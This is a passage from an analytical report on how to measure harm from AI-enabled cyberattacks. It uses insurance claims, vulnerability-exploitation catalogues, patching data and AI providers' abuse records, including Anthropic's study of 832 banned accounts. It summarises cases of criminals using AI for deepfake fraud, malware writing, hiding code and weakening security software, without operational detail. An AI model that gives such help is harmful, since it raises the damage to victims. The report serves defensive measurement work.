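**Harm to others.** After the attack on Jaguar Land Rover in August 2025, the carmaker went from a profit of £398 million to a loss of £485 million, according to Chubb. The attack cost the UK economy an estimated £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. Even if the attack caused the full £883 million change in the carmaker's results, more than half of that estimated loss fell on others. Suppliers with their own insurance may claim for some of it, but an average cost per claim would not show that these losses came from one attack.

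Lawsuits and repairs can continue for years, so early data understates the number and cost of recent claims. The number of ransomware incidents in NetDiligence's data fell from 757 in 2020 to 397 in 2024, which NetDiligence attributes to late reporting rather than a real decline. Resilience expects the severity of its 2026 claims to rise as they mature. A fair comparison between two years uses claims of the same age, for example each year's claims as they stood 12 months after that year ended.

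Insurers can affect how much their clients lose, since many require a minimum level of security before they sell a policy and some help during an attack. Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) reports that the company recovered $21.8 million in stolen funds for clients in 2025 and that 86% of its ransomware victims refused to pay. In Verizon's broader collection of cases, 69% did not pay. Firms without such help probably lose more per incident than otherwise similar clients of Coalition. It is less clear whether they have incidents more often, because firms that expect to be attacked have more reason to buy insurance.

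Claims also include some losses unrelated to attacks, which an estimate of misuse has to subtract. Lawsuits over the collection of personal data, often through tracking software on ordinary websites, made up 16.7% of Resilience's claims in the first half of 2026 and drove much of the recent rise in its claim frequency.

### What insurers record about AI

The insurer Resilience reports that it could not attribute any of its clients' losses in the first half of 2026 to AI. The same report describes criminals using AI-generated voices of a chief executive and a lawyer to persuade a finance chief to wire money. Resilience recovered the full amount, so there was no loss to record.

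The result also depends on how Resilience classifies losses. Its categories describe what failed, such as an employee's judgement, a supplier or an unpatched system, so a convincing email counts as social engineering whether a person or a model wrote it. Resilience says that social engineering's share of its losses rose from 17.7% in the first half of 2024 to 85.3% two years later, and that AI has made this kind of deception more convincing.

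That increase looks much smaller in dollars. Multiplying Resilience's claim frequency, share of claims with a loss, severity, and share of losses due to social engineering gives about $470,000 per 100 policies in the first half of 2024, $1.0 million in the second half, and $630,000 in the first half of 2026. The share rose mainly because other losses fell sharply, especially those from attacks on suppliers. The latest figure will grow as claims mature, but the data so far don't show a fivefold increase in losses from social engineering.

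IBM, by contrast, reports that attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches. Impersonation with deepfakes (imitated voices or video) made up 45% of these attacks, according to Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). IBM relies on what people at the breached organisations believe about the attacker's methods, which they may not be able to tell from the evidence. AI also may not have caused the extra $1 million that IBM associates with it. Financial firms were among the most frequent targets of the AI-enabled attacks, and breaches in that sector cost an average of $6.3 million across all attack methods.

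Regulators' data can't settle the disagreement. US insurers have had to report totals such as the number of claims and the premiums they collected, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of state insurance regulators. These totals don't show what tools the attackers used.

Changes in policy wording could make future records harder to compare. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, find that most AI risk falls under policies that don't mention AI, and that insurers have begun to write exclusions. Their main concern is damage by AI agents that the policyholder uses. An exclusion limited to such damage would leave ordinary cyberattacks in the claims data, but a broader exclusion of losses "arising from AI" might also remove attacks in which the criminal used AI.

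Excluding AI-enabled attacks from cover could have a large effect on claims data. If AI played a part in a quarter of losses and half of all policies excluded those losses, paid claims would fall by an eighth without any change in crime. An exclusion would also give insurers a reason to look for evidence of AI and victims a reason not to find it. Explicit cover for AI-enabled attacks would be better for the data, because adjusters would have a reason to record AI use without a dispute over payment.

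So far, some large cyber insurers seem to cover such attacks under their ordinary policies. Chubb says its cyber products address all kinds of incidents, including those related to AI, and Coalition argued in December 2026 that most AI risk belongs in cyber policies and in professional cover for technology firms. Anyone comparing claims from different years should still check whether the policy wording has changed.

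### Choosing a figure for a scenario

| Scenario | Severity to start from | Main adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Diverted payment at a small firm | Coalition, $141,000 | Add money that an uninsured victim would not have recovered |
| Ransomware at a small or medium-sized firm | Coalition, $262,000, or NetDiligence, $631,000 | Check whether the figure covers the whole cost or only the insured part |
| Attack on a US firm with revenue above $1 billion | Chubb, $4.4 million | Add losses below the deductible and above the limit |
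| Theft of thousands of records from a large organisation | IBM, $4.99 million | Take the frequency from another source |
| Attack that stops a whole supply chain | None of these averages | Use the methods in "Estimating harms that are rare or have never happened" |

The cost figure should come from the country being studied where possible, because IBM's average for the United States is $11.5 million, more than twice its global average.

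If no source covers firms of the right size, NetDiligence's data can be used to roughly adjust the cost of an incident for a firm's revenue. Its large companies have 116 times the revenue of its smaller ones on average, but their incidents cost only 39 times as much. Cost therefore rises about sixfold for every tenfold rise in revenue, and assuming that losses are a fixed percentage of revenue would overstate the cost for large firms.

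Scaling up the smaller firms' average ($264,000, at average revenue of $108 million) gives about $1.5 million for a firm with revenue of $1 billion. NetDiligence's actual average for firms with revenue between $300 million and $2 billion is $2.0 million, but two of the 508 claims in that group exceeded $100 million each. Without them, the average would be about $1.6 million. As with the survey averages, such outliers belong in an estimate of total harm but not in one for a typical firm.

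The choice of severity can matter more than the assumed effect of AI. Suppose AI raises the frequency of ransomware by 20% among a million firms like Coalition's clients. The baseline is 1 million × 0.32% × $262,000, or about $840 million a year, so the extra damage is about $170 million. If the $262,000 covered only the insured part of the loss, dividing by NetDiligence's 69% would raise the extra damage to about $240 million. Using IBM's $4.99 million as the severity instead would raise the extra damage to $3.2 billion.

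## Estimating how often attacks succeed from vulnerability exploitation data

Insurance claims are filed only after an attack has caused a loss, so they can't show how many attempts fail. Records of software flaws help estimate the probability of success because they show how many flaws attackers use, how soon attackers start using them and how long the flaws stay unfixed. The newest records run to autumn 2026, several months after the arrival of AI models that can find flaws in large numbers.

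### The lists of vulnerabilities

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should prevent, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is a working method for using the flaw. The software's maker usually releases a patch, an update that removes the flaw, but users stay exposed until they install it.

The public CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each disclosed vulnerability a number and had more than 318,000 entries in June 2026, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Most have never been used in a known attack, so the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. When CISA created it in 2021, it also ordered federal agencies to patch the listed flaws by set deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies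 to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

A flaw needs a CVE number and evidence that attackers have exploited it to enter the catalogue. The catalogue therefore lags behind the attacks, as Hinton (2026) points out in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*. The catalogue also lists each flaw once, whether attackers used it against one firm or ten thousand.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives every CVE a probability that attackers will exploit it in the next 30 days and a percentile that ranks it against the others (GitHub, 2024). Only the probability should be used in calculations. Most CVEs have almost no chance of being exploited, so one that ranks above 95% of the others can still have a low probability.

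### Checking the probabilities

Suppose that 1,000 vulnerabilities have an EPSS score of 5%. If the scores are well calibrated, attackers should exploit about 50 of them within 30 days. If each vulnerability were exploited independently, chance alone would usually put the count between 37 and 63. The actual range may be somewhat wider because attackers often start exploiting several flaws in one product together. A count of 100 would mean that the true probability was about 10%. Repeating the check at 1%, 20% and 50% shows whether the scores are well calibrated across the whole range.

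A model can rank flaws well by how likely they are to be exploited and still misestimate how many attackers will exploit. Halving every probability in a well-calibrated model would leave the ranking unchanged, but the model would then predict 25 exploited flaws where attackers exploit 50. Version 5 of EPSS, released in June 2026, raised the system's score for ranking exploited flaws above unexploited ones from 0.514 to 0.633, where a random guess gets about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. Empirical Security also refined the calibration in version 5, so that its probabilities match observed exploitation more closely.

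The calibration check can only use exploitation that somebody noticed. If sensors miss half of the exploited flaws, a count of 50 means 100 were exploited, and a model that looks perfectly calibrated predicts half the true number.

Calibration could also help detect a change in attackers' abilities. The developers retrain EPSS on recent attacks, and CrowdStrike notes that this captures shifts in what attackers do. Retraining helps defenders, but it also hides these shifts because the new scores already account for them. A version frozen before the newest AI models appeared could reveal them. If that version gave each of 1,000 flaws a 5% chance of being exploited, we would expect attackers to exploit about 50. If they exploited 80, AI might explain the extra 30, but so might better sensors.

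### How many flaws attackers exploit

The number of flaws recorded as exploited depends mostly on who is counting. CISA added 82 flaws to its catalogue in the first half of 2026, while the security firm Flashpoint listed 239, according to Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*. VulnCheck, which keeps a broader catalogue, found 495 (Garrity, 2026, *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 141 exploited flaws from January to August 2026 and 127 in the whole of 2025, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*.

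| Catalogue | Period in 2026 | Newly exploited flaws | Per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | January to June | 495 | 83 |
| Flashpoint | January to June | 239 | 40 |
| Google | January to August | 141 | 18 |
| CISA | January to June | 82 | 14 |

VulnCheck runs decoy machines and saw attackers use 61 flaws against them. CISA had listed only 12 of those, so its low number does not mean that exploitation of the flaws it leaves out is doubtful.

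Growth also differs between the catalogues. VulnCheck's count rose by 10%, or about 45 flaws, from the previous six months. Google's monthly average rose by two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6. Hinton reports that Cisco's research unit, Talos, found that additions to CISA's catalogue were up 37% from a year earlier.

Some of the growth comes from better recording. In VulnCheck's data, 79 different organisations were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw, and CISA was first for only 19 of the 495. The large increase in exploited flaws since 2024 closely follows a decision by three firms that protect WordPress websites to assign far more CVE numbers to faults in WordPress add-ons. An attack on a fault without a number would not have counted. VulnCheck itself issued the numbers for 34 of the 495 flaws, which is nearly as many as the whole increase from the previous six months, though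 it presumably issued some in that period too.

Disclosures have grown even faster, because defenders now use AI to search old code. Google's figures show 5,045 new CVEs in January 2026 and 10,740 in August. Microsoft published about 100 flaws a month until June, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Talos counted three September flaws and one October flaw that attackers had already exploited when Microsoft released its patches.

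The share of disclosed flaws that are exploited is a poor measure of danger. In VulnCheck's data, the ratio of newly exploited to newly published flaws fell from 2.7% in late 2023 to 1.4% in early 2026, although the number exploited rose. Multiplying this year's disclosures by the 2023 ratio would predict about twice as many exploited flaws as VulnCheck found.

Attackers don't seem to exploit flaws found by AI more often than other flaws. VulnCheck traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery and found evidence that 14 of them (1.3%) had been exploited. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be between about 0.7% and 2.2%, and many of the flaws are too recent for a final count. Flaws that defenders find with AI can still add to the exploitation figures. For example, an AI research agent found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using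 it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups followed within a week. Such cases raise the number of exploited flaws and shorten the average time to exploitation, even if none of the attackers used AI.

### How soon exploitation starts

In VulnCheck's data, the median time from the publication of a flaw to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The age breakdown in *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) suggests that this drop does not reflect a marked acceleration in exploitation.

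| Age of the flaw at first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year | 36% | 30% |

The share exploited within a month barely changed, from 38% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. The median fell mainly because fewer of the flaws were more than a year old. Attackers may have turned to newer flaws, but VulnCheck also counted 45% more CVEs than in the previous six months, so attackers had many more new flaws to choose from.

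The security firm Rapid7 reports much shorter times. It found that 71% of exploitation in the third quarter of 2026 started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited after three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*). Most of the gap between Rapid7's and VulnCheck's figures probably comes from which flaws each firm counted. In an earlier analysis of severe flaws only, Rapid7 found that the median time from publication to entry in CISA's catalogue was 5.0 days in 2025, down from 8.5.

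These figures leave out flaws that attackers never exploit, which are the great majority. An average of three days therefore doesn't mean that a newly disclosed flaw will probably be exploited within three days. Averages grouped by disclosure date also tend to be too low for recent flaws, because some of those flaws will be exploited later. Suppose three flaws are disclosed on the same day, and attackers exploit them after 5, 50 and 500 days. An average calculated after 100 days includes only the first two and comes to 27.5 days, while the final average will be 185.

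A better measure divides the number of flaws exploited within a fixed time by all flaws published. Roughly 200 of the flaws published in the first half of 2026, a little under 0.6%, had evidence of exploitation within 31 days. Garrity gives 194 for 2025 and 196 for 2024, so the number was steady while the share fell.

### How long flaws stay open

The time to patch matters as much as the time to exploit, because an attack on a patched machine fails. According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), organisations fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws they had in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Organisations had partly fixed another 58% and left only 16% untouched, according to CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR*.

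Organisations closed more instances of KEV flaws within four weeks in 2025 than in 2024, but a larger share remained open. Qualys, a security firm that supplied more than a billion patching records to Verizon, counts "instances", which are roughly single flaws on single machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that the number of instances of KEV flaws rose by 78% in a year, from 295.8 million to 527.3 million. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 27% of instances were still open in 2024 and 35% in 2025. Organisations therefore closed about 216 million instances within four weeks in 2024 and 343 million in 2025, an increase of 59%.

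Qualys also reports that the median time from detecting a flaw to closing it stayed at nine days. This figure and Verizon's 43 days can both be correct if Qualys measured the time to fix a single machine and Verizon measured the time until an organisation had fixed its last one. An October 2026 figure from the ratings firm Moody's is higher still, with a median of 87 days for known exploited flaws (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*). The difference between 43 and 87 days would show that patch times doubled within a year only if Verizon and Moody's measured the same thing in similar organisations.

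Slower patching has probably given attackers more extra time than faster exploitation has. In 2024, Verizon's median time to patch was 32 days and Rapid7's median time to exploitation was 8.5 days, so a typical severe flaw was under attack and unpatched for about 24 days. In 2025 the medians were 43 and 5 days, which leaves 38 days. Slower patching accounts for 11 of the 14.5 extra days, and faster exploitation for 3.5. These estimates are rough because the two firms measure from different events and the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. They do suggest a limit on how much time even faster exploitation could add. If AI cut the five days to zero, the window would grow only from 38 days to 43.

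New patching rules for federal agencies could make the KEV catalogue grow faster for a reason unrelated to AI. In June 2026 CISA (2026) told agencies to patch high-risk flaws quickly and defer lower-risk ones. The deadline now depends on whether the machine is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it gives them. Deadlines range from three to 60 days, according to Inside Privacy, and agencies have 180 days, until early December 2026, to comply with the rules. If all four factors indicate high risk, agencies must also look for signs that someone has already broken in, as CyberScoop reports. Those searches may uncover exploitation that would previously have gone unnoticed.

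### How 31% became a figure about AI

Verizon's best-known finding is that attackers got in by exploiting vulnerabilities in 31% of breaches, up from 20% a year earlier. This was the first time exploitation ranked ahead of stolen passwords. The figure excludes breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their access, and it does not show whether attackers used AI.

Many readers took it differently. Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* had the headline "AI Helped Hackers Exploit Vulnerabilities in 31% of Recent Breaches". ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cyber response team, repeated the claim in the title of *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), citing Hackread as its source. The hospital trade magazine Healthcare Innovation published *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds*.

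Verizon's press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), encouraged the mistake by attaching the words "in an AI world" to the 31% and adding that AI was cutting the time to exploit a flaw from months to hours. In the same release, Verizon acknowledges that the data, which end in October 2025, predate the latest models. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) attributes the rise to slow patching, because AI-assisted vulnerability research took off only after the data end. Verizon's evidence on AI comes from a separate study of banned AI accounts, which does not show how many breaches involved AI.

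Making this error with GovAI's baseline of $500 billion a year would attribute 31% of the damage, or $155 billion, to AI without any evidence that AI was involved. Townsend reports that Rapid7 did look for signs of AI in the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, and found them in 8%. The 8% measures how many incidents showed signs of AI, not how much damage AI caused.

The rise from 20% to 31% is in exploitation's share of breaches, so it doesn't by itself show that exploitation increased. If the number of exploitation breaches had stayed the same, other breaches would have had to fall by 44% to produce this rise. That seems unlikely, so exploitation probably did increase, but Verizon's mix of cases changes from year to year. In Rapid7's own investigations in 2025, the most common way in was a valid account with weak or missing multi-factor login, at 43.9%. A firm's clients and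 the kind of help they ask for evidently affect which entry method is most common in its data.

### Which factors the data can set

Patching records come closest to measuring the probability of success. If an attacker tries a KEV flaw four weeks after its listing, on a machine picked at random from those that had the flaw, Qualys's figures imply that the machine would still be unpatched 27% of the time in 2024 and 35% in 2025. The attacker's chance of finding it unpatched rises by 30% even if their tools and skill stay the same, so it would be a mistake to attribute that increase to AI. The 35% is an upper limit for this kind of attempt, since other defences may stop the attack. Attackers who first scan for unpatched machines will succeed more often per attempt, so anyone making the estimate has to state whether a scan counts as an attempt.

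An EPSS score of 5% means a 5% chance that someone, somewhere, will exploit the flaw within 30 days. This is easy to confuse with the chance that an attack on a particular firm succeeds, which also depends on whether the firm runs the software, whether it has patched the flaw and what other defences it has.

In Verizon's data, 31% of breaches came through vulnerabilities. If AI made attacks through vulnerabilities succeed 20% more often and changed nothing else, the total number of breaches would rise by about 6% (0.31 × 20%). This assumes that the population being estimated resembles Verizon's cases.

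None of these sources gives the number of attempted attacks, because the catalogues list vulnerabilities rather than attacks. They don't record losses, so the harm per successful attack has to be estimated from insurance claims or surveys. They also don't record whether attackers used AI.

### Early sign of uplift or older trend

Google's data offer the best statistical case that AI is already helping attackers. The data separate zero-days, which attackers exploit before a patch exists, from n-days, which they exploit after disclosure. Zero-days rose from an average of eight a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. Subtracting them from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026, about two and a half times as many. Google's researchers think attackers may be using language models to turn published patches and announcements into exploits more quickly. AI would plausibly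 help most with this work, because a patch shows where the flaw was.

But attackers also had far more disclosed flaws to work with. If disclosures in 2025 ran at about the rate of January 2026, attackers exploited roughly 0.21% of them, compared with 0.23% in 2026. Exploited flaws would then have grown roughly in proportion to disclosed ones. Defenders' AI may have caused much of the increase in exploited flaws by adding to the number disclosed, which is an effect of AI but not misuse.

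The evidence for an older trend comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, which measures the average time from a patch to the first known exploitation. *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026) reports that this average fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to 44 in 2020, 32 in 2021–22 and five in 2023. It then fell to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 in 2025, meaning that exploitation came before the patch on average. Of the total fall of 70 days, 58 came by 2023, when AI models were of little use for writing exploits. The average can only be negative if it includes zero-days, so part of the later fall may reflect more zero-days rather than faster exploitation of published patches.

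AI could still have contributed to an older trend by keeping it going after its earlier causes ran out. IBM (2026) attributes a 44% increase in attacks that began through public-facing applications to missing login controls and "AI-enabled vulnerability discovery". There is also at least one direct case of attackers using AI this way. According to beSpacific's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, Google reported in May 2026 that hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw, and that Google may have stopped them before a planned mass attack. This shows that attackers can do it, but one case isn't enough to estimate how often they do.

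The speed of exploitation is therefore weak evidence of uplift, since it was increasing before AI could have been responsible. The rise in n-days is somewhat stronger evidence, though more disclosure could explain it. If AI were giving attackers a large advantage, even a broad catalogue should show more flaws being exploited within a month of publication. VulnCheck's count of about 200 in the first half of 2026 shows no such increase, but it includes at most three months of Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models behind the surge in disclosures, which Talos says arrived in April. The count for the second half of the year will be a fairer test, provided VulnCheck compares it with earlier counts made equally soon after the period ended and with the same set of sensors.

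## Reading the abuse records of AI providers

Vulnerability catalogues and insurance claims rarely show whether an attacker used AI. AI providers can often see this directly, because attackers type their requests into the providers' systems. Providers publish three kinds of evidence. Case studies describe selected operations in detail. Counts give the number of accounts a provider has banned or reports it has filed. Rates give the share of misuse in a sample drawn from all use. Only rates lead directly to an estimate of attempts per year, because the other two lack a denominator.

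### What the companies publish

Anthropic publishes case studies and counts, and it is testing a method that could produce rates. The pilot began in February 2026 and involves outside groups including METR and a lab at the University of Oxford. The researchers write a fixed set of questions, and Anthropic's model Claude answers them for each conversation in a sample. If one question were whether the user was trying to defraud somebody, the share of yes answers would be a misuse rate, though Claude's mistakes could make it inaccurate.

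OpenAI mostly publishes case studies. It disrupted and reported more than 40 networks in the 20 months or so to October 2025, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). A network can be a few accounts or a large criminal business, so the total is a poor measure of the volume of misuse.

OpenAI comes closest to giving a rate in its figures on scams. *Scam-Spotting and Stopping* estimates that people send ChatGPT about 15 million messages a month to check whether something is a scam, and that three people use it for protection for every attempt by a scammer to misuse it. These figures can't be combined to get the number of scam attempts (dividing 15 million by three would give five million a month), because the first counts messages and the second compares people with attempts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) also puts the ratio at "up to" three, which makes three an upper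 limit.

Even that limit depends on how many scammers OpenAI recognises. People who ask whether a text message is a scam state their purpose openly, but a request to translate a friendly message could come from a scammer or from someone with a friend abroad. OpenAI acknowledges a "gray zone" of such requests. The true ratio of protection to misuse is therefore probably lower than the published one.

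Google's threat reports are also built on cases. Google Threat Intelligence Group says its May 2026 edition draws on Mandiant's investigations, activity in Google's model Gemini and the team's own research. Microsoft publishes case reports too. In July 2026 it described a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same method in a case where the attacker used Claude. As of late 2026, none of the four companies appears to regularly publish a misuse rate based on a random sample of all use.

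### An eightfold rise in bans

Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures below come from the February 2025, August 2025 and January 2026 editions of the same web page.

| Period | Accounts banned | Change on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | −37% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | +110% |
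| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | +686% |

The number of Claude accounts Anthropic banned fell by a third in early 2025 and rose eightfold a year later, but these changes don't show that misuse fell and rose by the same amounts. Anthropic doesn't give the number of active accounts or break the bans down by reason. A single operator who opens accounts automatically could add many bans to the total, and so could a new tool for detecting such accounts.

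The stated grounds for a ban have also widened. The two editions from 2025 mention only breaches of the Usage Policy, which sets out what people may do with Claude. The two from 2026 add breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on which countries Anthropic serves. The total could therefore include people who used Claude for homework from an unsupported country as well as people who used it for extortion. The wider wording doesn't explain the latest jump, though, because it already applied to the second half of 2025.

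Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, users appealed 398,000 bans and Anthropic reversed 42,000, or 10.6%, up from about 4% in late 2024. If the same share of all bans were wrong, 1.2 million would have been mistakes. That is probably too high, because people who did nothing wrong have more reason to appeal, though some of them will have opened another account instead of appealing.

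The number of reports Anthropic makes to the US clearing house for child abuse material depends on its detection tools. Of 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching files against a list of known images. Most of the reports therefore concern existing material that somebody uploaded, a crime that AI did not make worse. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for unlisted images, and most of those would presumably have been missed without it. Trout and colleagues note more generally that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that criteria can change from one period to the next.

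### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is the most detailed public analysis of banned accounts. It examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of the accounts banned for that reason, chosen because the team had enough detail about them to identify what each user was trying to do.

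For each account, the team summarized the activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. It groups them under 14 tactics, which are broad aims such as gaining access or stealing data. The accounts covered all 14 tactics and 482 different techniques, with 13,873 observations in total. Accounts averaged 16.7 observations each, and the median account used 16 different techniques. An "observation" therefore seems to be one technique recorded for one account, however often the person used it, so 13,873 is not the number of attacks.

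| What the user wanted help with | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malicious software | 67.3% |
| Hiding malicious code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Weakening security software | 54.9% |
| Moving from one machine to others in a network | 6.5% |

Most of these users wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to move through a network they had already entered. But the percentages cover only accounts with enough detail to classify. They probably overrepresent persistent users, because someone who asked one suspicious question would leave little to classify. The typical malicious account may therefore involve fewer than 16 techniques.

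Verizon's 2026 report used an earlier version of the data, in which Guru and colleagues had provided 11 months of records covering 793 actors. They later extended the period to 12 months. If all 793 stayed in the study, the extra month added only 39 accounts, compared with an average of 72 a month before. Attackers may have been less active that month, or the team may have finished fewer investigations, but we can't tell which from the number of accounts.

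In Verizon's version, the median actor used AI for 15 techniques, and some used it for 40 or 50. TechTarget writes that attackers used AI "across 15" techniques, which misreports the median per actor as a total for all actors. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved uncommon techniques, which Verizon's researchers took as a sign that attackers mostly use AI to speed up familiar work. They added that this assessment might be out of date by publication.

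The 2.5% is a share of observations, so it could still involve many attackers. Up to 300 of the roughly 12,000 observations could concern uncommon techniques, and if each came from a different actor, more than a third of the 793 actors would have tried one. Familiar techniques can also do more damage if AI lets an attacker use them against more victims. Finally, the catalogue has no entry for an AI system that runs several stages of an attack by itself. That is the development that worries Guru and colleagues most, and it could not have been recorded as an uncommon technique.

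### What the risk score measures

Anthropic gave each account a score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts. "Threat", worth up to 35 points, covers the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection. "Vulnerability", worth up to 35, covers how far the model could help with the requested harm and which product the person used. "Impact", worth up to 30, covers actual or potential consequences. Claude grades the user's skill, and automated classifiers supply part of the impact score.

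Guru and colleagues deliberately chose a sum, whereas expected harm is a product. In their example, a person uses Claude to write working malicious software, and there is no sign yet that anyone has deployed it. A product would score this case as zero because it has no victim, but Anthropic wants its investigators to see such cases early.

That is a sensible way to decide which accounts to investigate, but it makes the score unsuitable for estimating harm. If one account gets 30 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, and another gets 20 for each, both score 60, although the first has no identified consequences. An account that scores 60 also isn't twice as harmful as one that scores 30. Guru and colleagues say that the scores measure how concerning a case is and don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

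The score doesn't measure uplift either, although the study sometimes treats it that way. A skilled criminal with clear intent gets a high threat score even if Claude did nothing the criminal couldn't have done alone. Only part of the vulnerability score concerns what the model added, and that part is based on what the model could do for the request, without comparing it to what the same person would have managed without the model.

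The team checked whether one component of the score largely determined the results. Removing technical skill from the score left the ranking of accounts almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its score, at 0.27. For example, the state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 received the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30. These checks suggest that the ranking is stable, but they can't show that it matches the damage done, because the study has no independent measure of damage.

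### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The study's main finding is that the share of accounts scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. This difference of 22.6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. If the two halves contained similar numbers of accounts, random variation would rarely produce a difference of more than seven points.

A change in detection is a much more plausible explanation. Suppose 10,000 malicious accounts use Claude in each of two half-years, and 3,350 of them are medium risk or higher each time. The attackers don't change, but Anthropic gets better at finding and documenting the riskier accounts.

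| | Malicious accounts | Share documented | Accounts in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, medium risk or higher | 3,350 | 10% | 335 |
| First half, low risk | 6,650 | 10% | 665 |
| Second half, medium risk or higher | 3,350 | 25.4% | 851 |
| Second half, low risk | 6,650 | 10% | 665 |

In the invented population, the riskier accounts make up 33.5% of accounts in the first half (335 of 1,000) and 56.1% in the second (851 of 1,516), which exactly matches the published result.

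Anthropic documented 33.5 ÷ 66.5 = 0.50 riskier accounts for each low-risk one in the first half and 56.1 ÷ 43.9 = 1.28 in the second, about 2.5 times as many. This increase equals the true change in the ratio multiplied by the change in how well Anthropic documents riskier accounts relative to low-risk ones. A 2.5-fold improvement in relative detection would therefore account for the whole rise. This could happen even if Anthropic found the same number of riskier accounts as before, because it could spend less time on low-risk accounts and find fewer of them.

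Smaller changes in detection would explain part of the rise. If the first-half share was accurate and relative detection improved by half, the true second-half share was about 46%. The data could also understate the rise. If dangerous users learned to hide and relative detection got worse by a quarter, the true share was about 63%.

Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed, but they think attackers changed too, because users increasingly asked for help with work inside a victim's network. Searches for valid accounts rose by 8.9% and automated data theft by 6.2%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the development of malicious tools by 12%. These changes fit a shift towards later stages of attacks, but better detection of risky accounts would produce the same pattern. They are also small next to the rise of two thirds in the share of riskier accounts, and the median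 number of techniques stayed at 16.

According to the study, the growth is concentrated among users whose activities carry the most risk, such as moving between machines in a network. Only 54 accounts did that in the whole year. If both halves of the year had the same number of accounts, a rise of 22.6 points means about 94 more accounts at medium risk or higher. Even if all 54 appeared in the second half, they could explain only a little over half of that increase.

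A threshold can also make a modest shift in scores look large. Anthropic doesn't say how widely the scores vary. If they followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about six points would raise the share above the threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%. An updated classifier could cause that increase by adding a few points for intent or potential impact.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter summary of the study, describes the rise more cautiously, as "evidence consistent with" AI making attackers more of a threat, which is about the strongest claim the data support. The study also states that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing, but it gives only shares for the two halves, and a share can rise while the number falls.

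Anthropic could test the explanation by running the same detector over stored activity from both periods and scoring the results the same way. It could also publish how many accounts were found by automated detection and how many by investigators. Comparing this study with a future one will be harder, because Anthropic has since updated its classifiers to look for the highest-risk users. The next sample will probably contain more of these users even if attackers stay the same.

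### What a case study can establish

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says in it that the cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. In most of the cyber operations described, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack. In the 832-account study, by contrast, most users wanted help with preparation. The two findings are compatible, because a collection of unusual cases should look different from a broader set of accounts.

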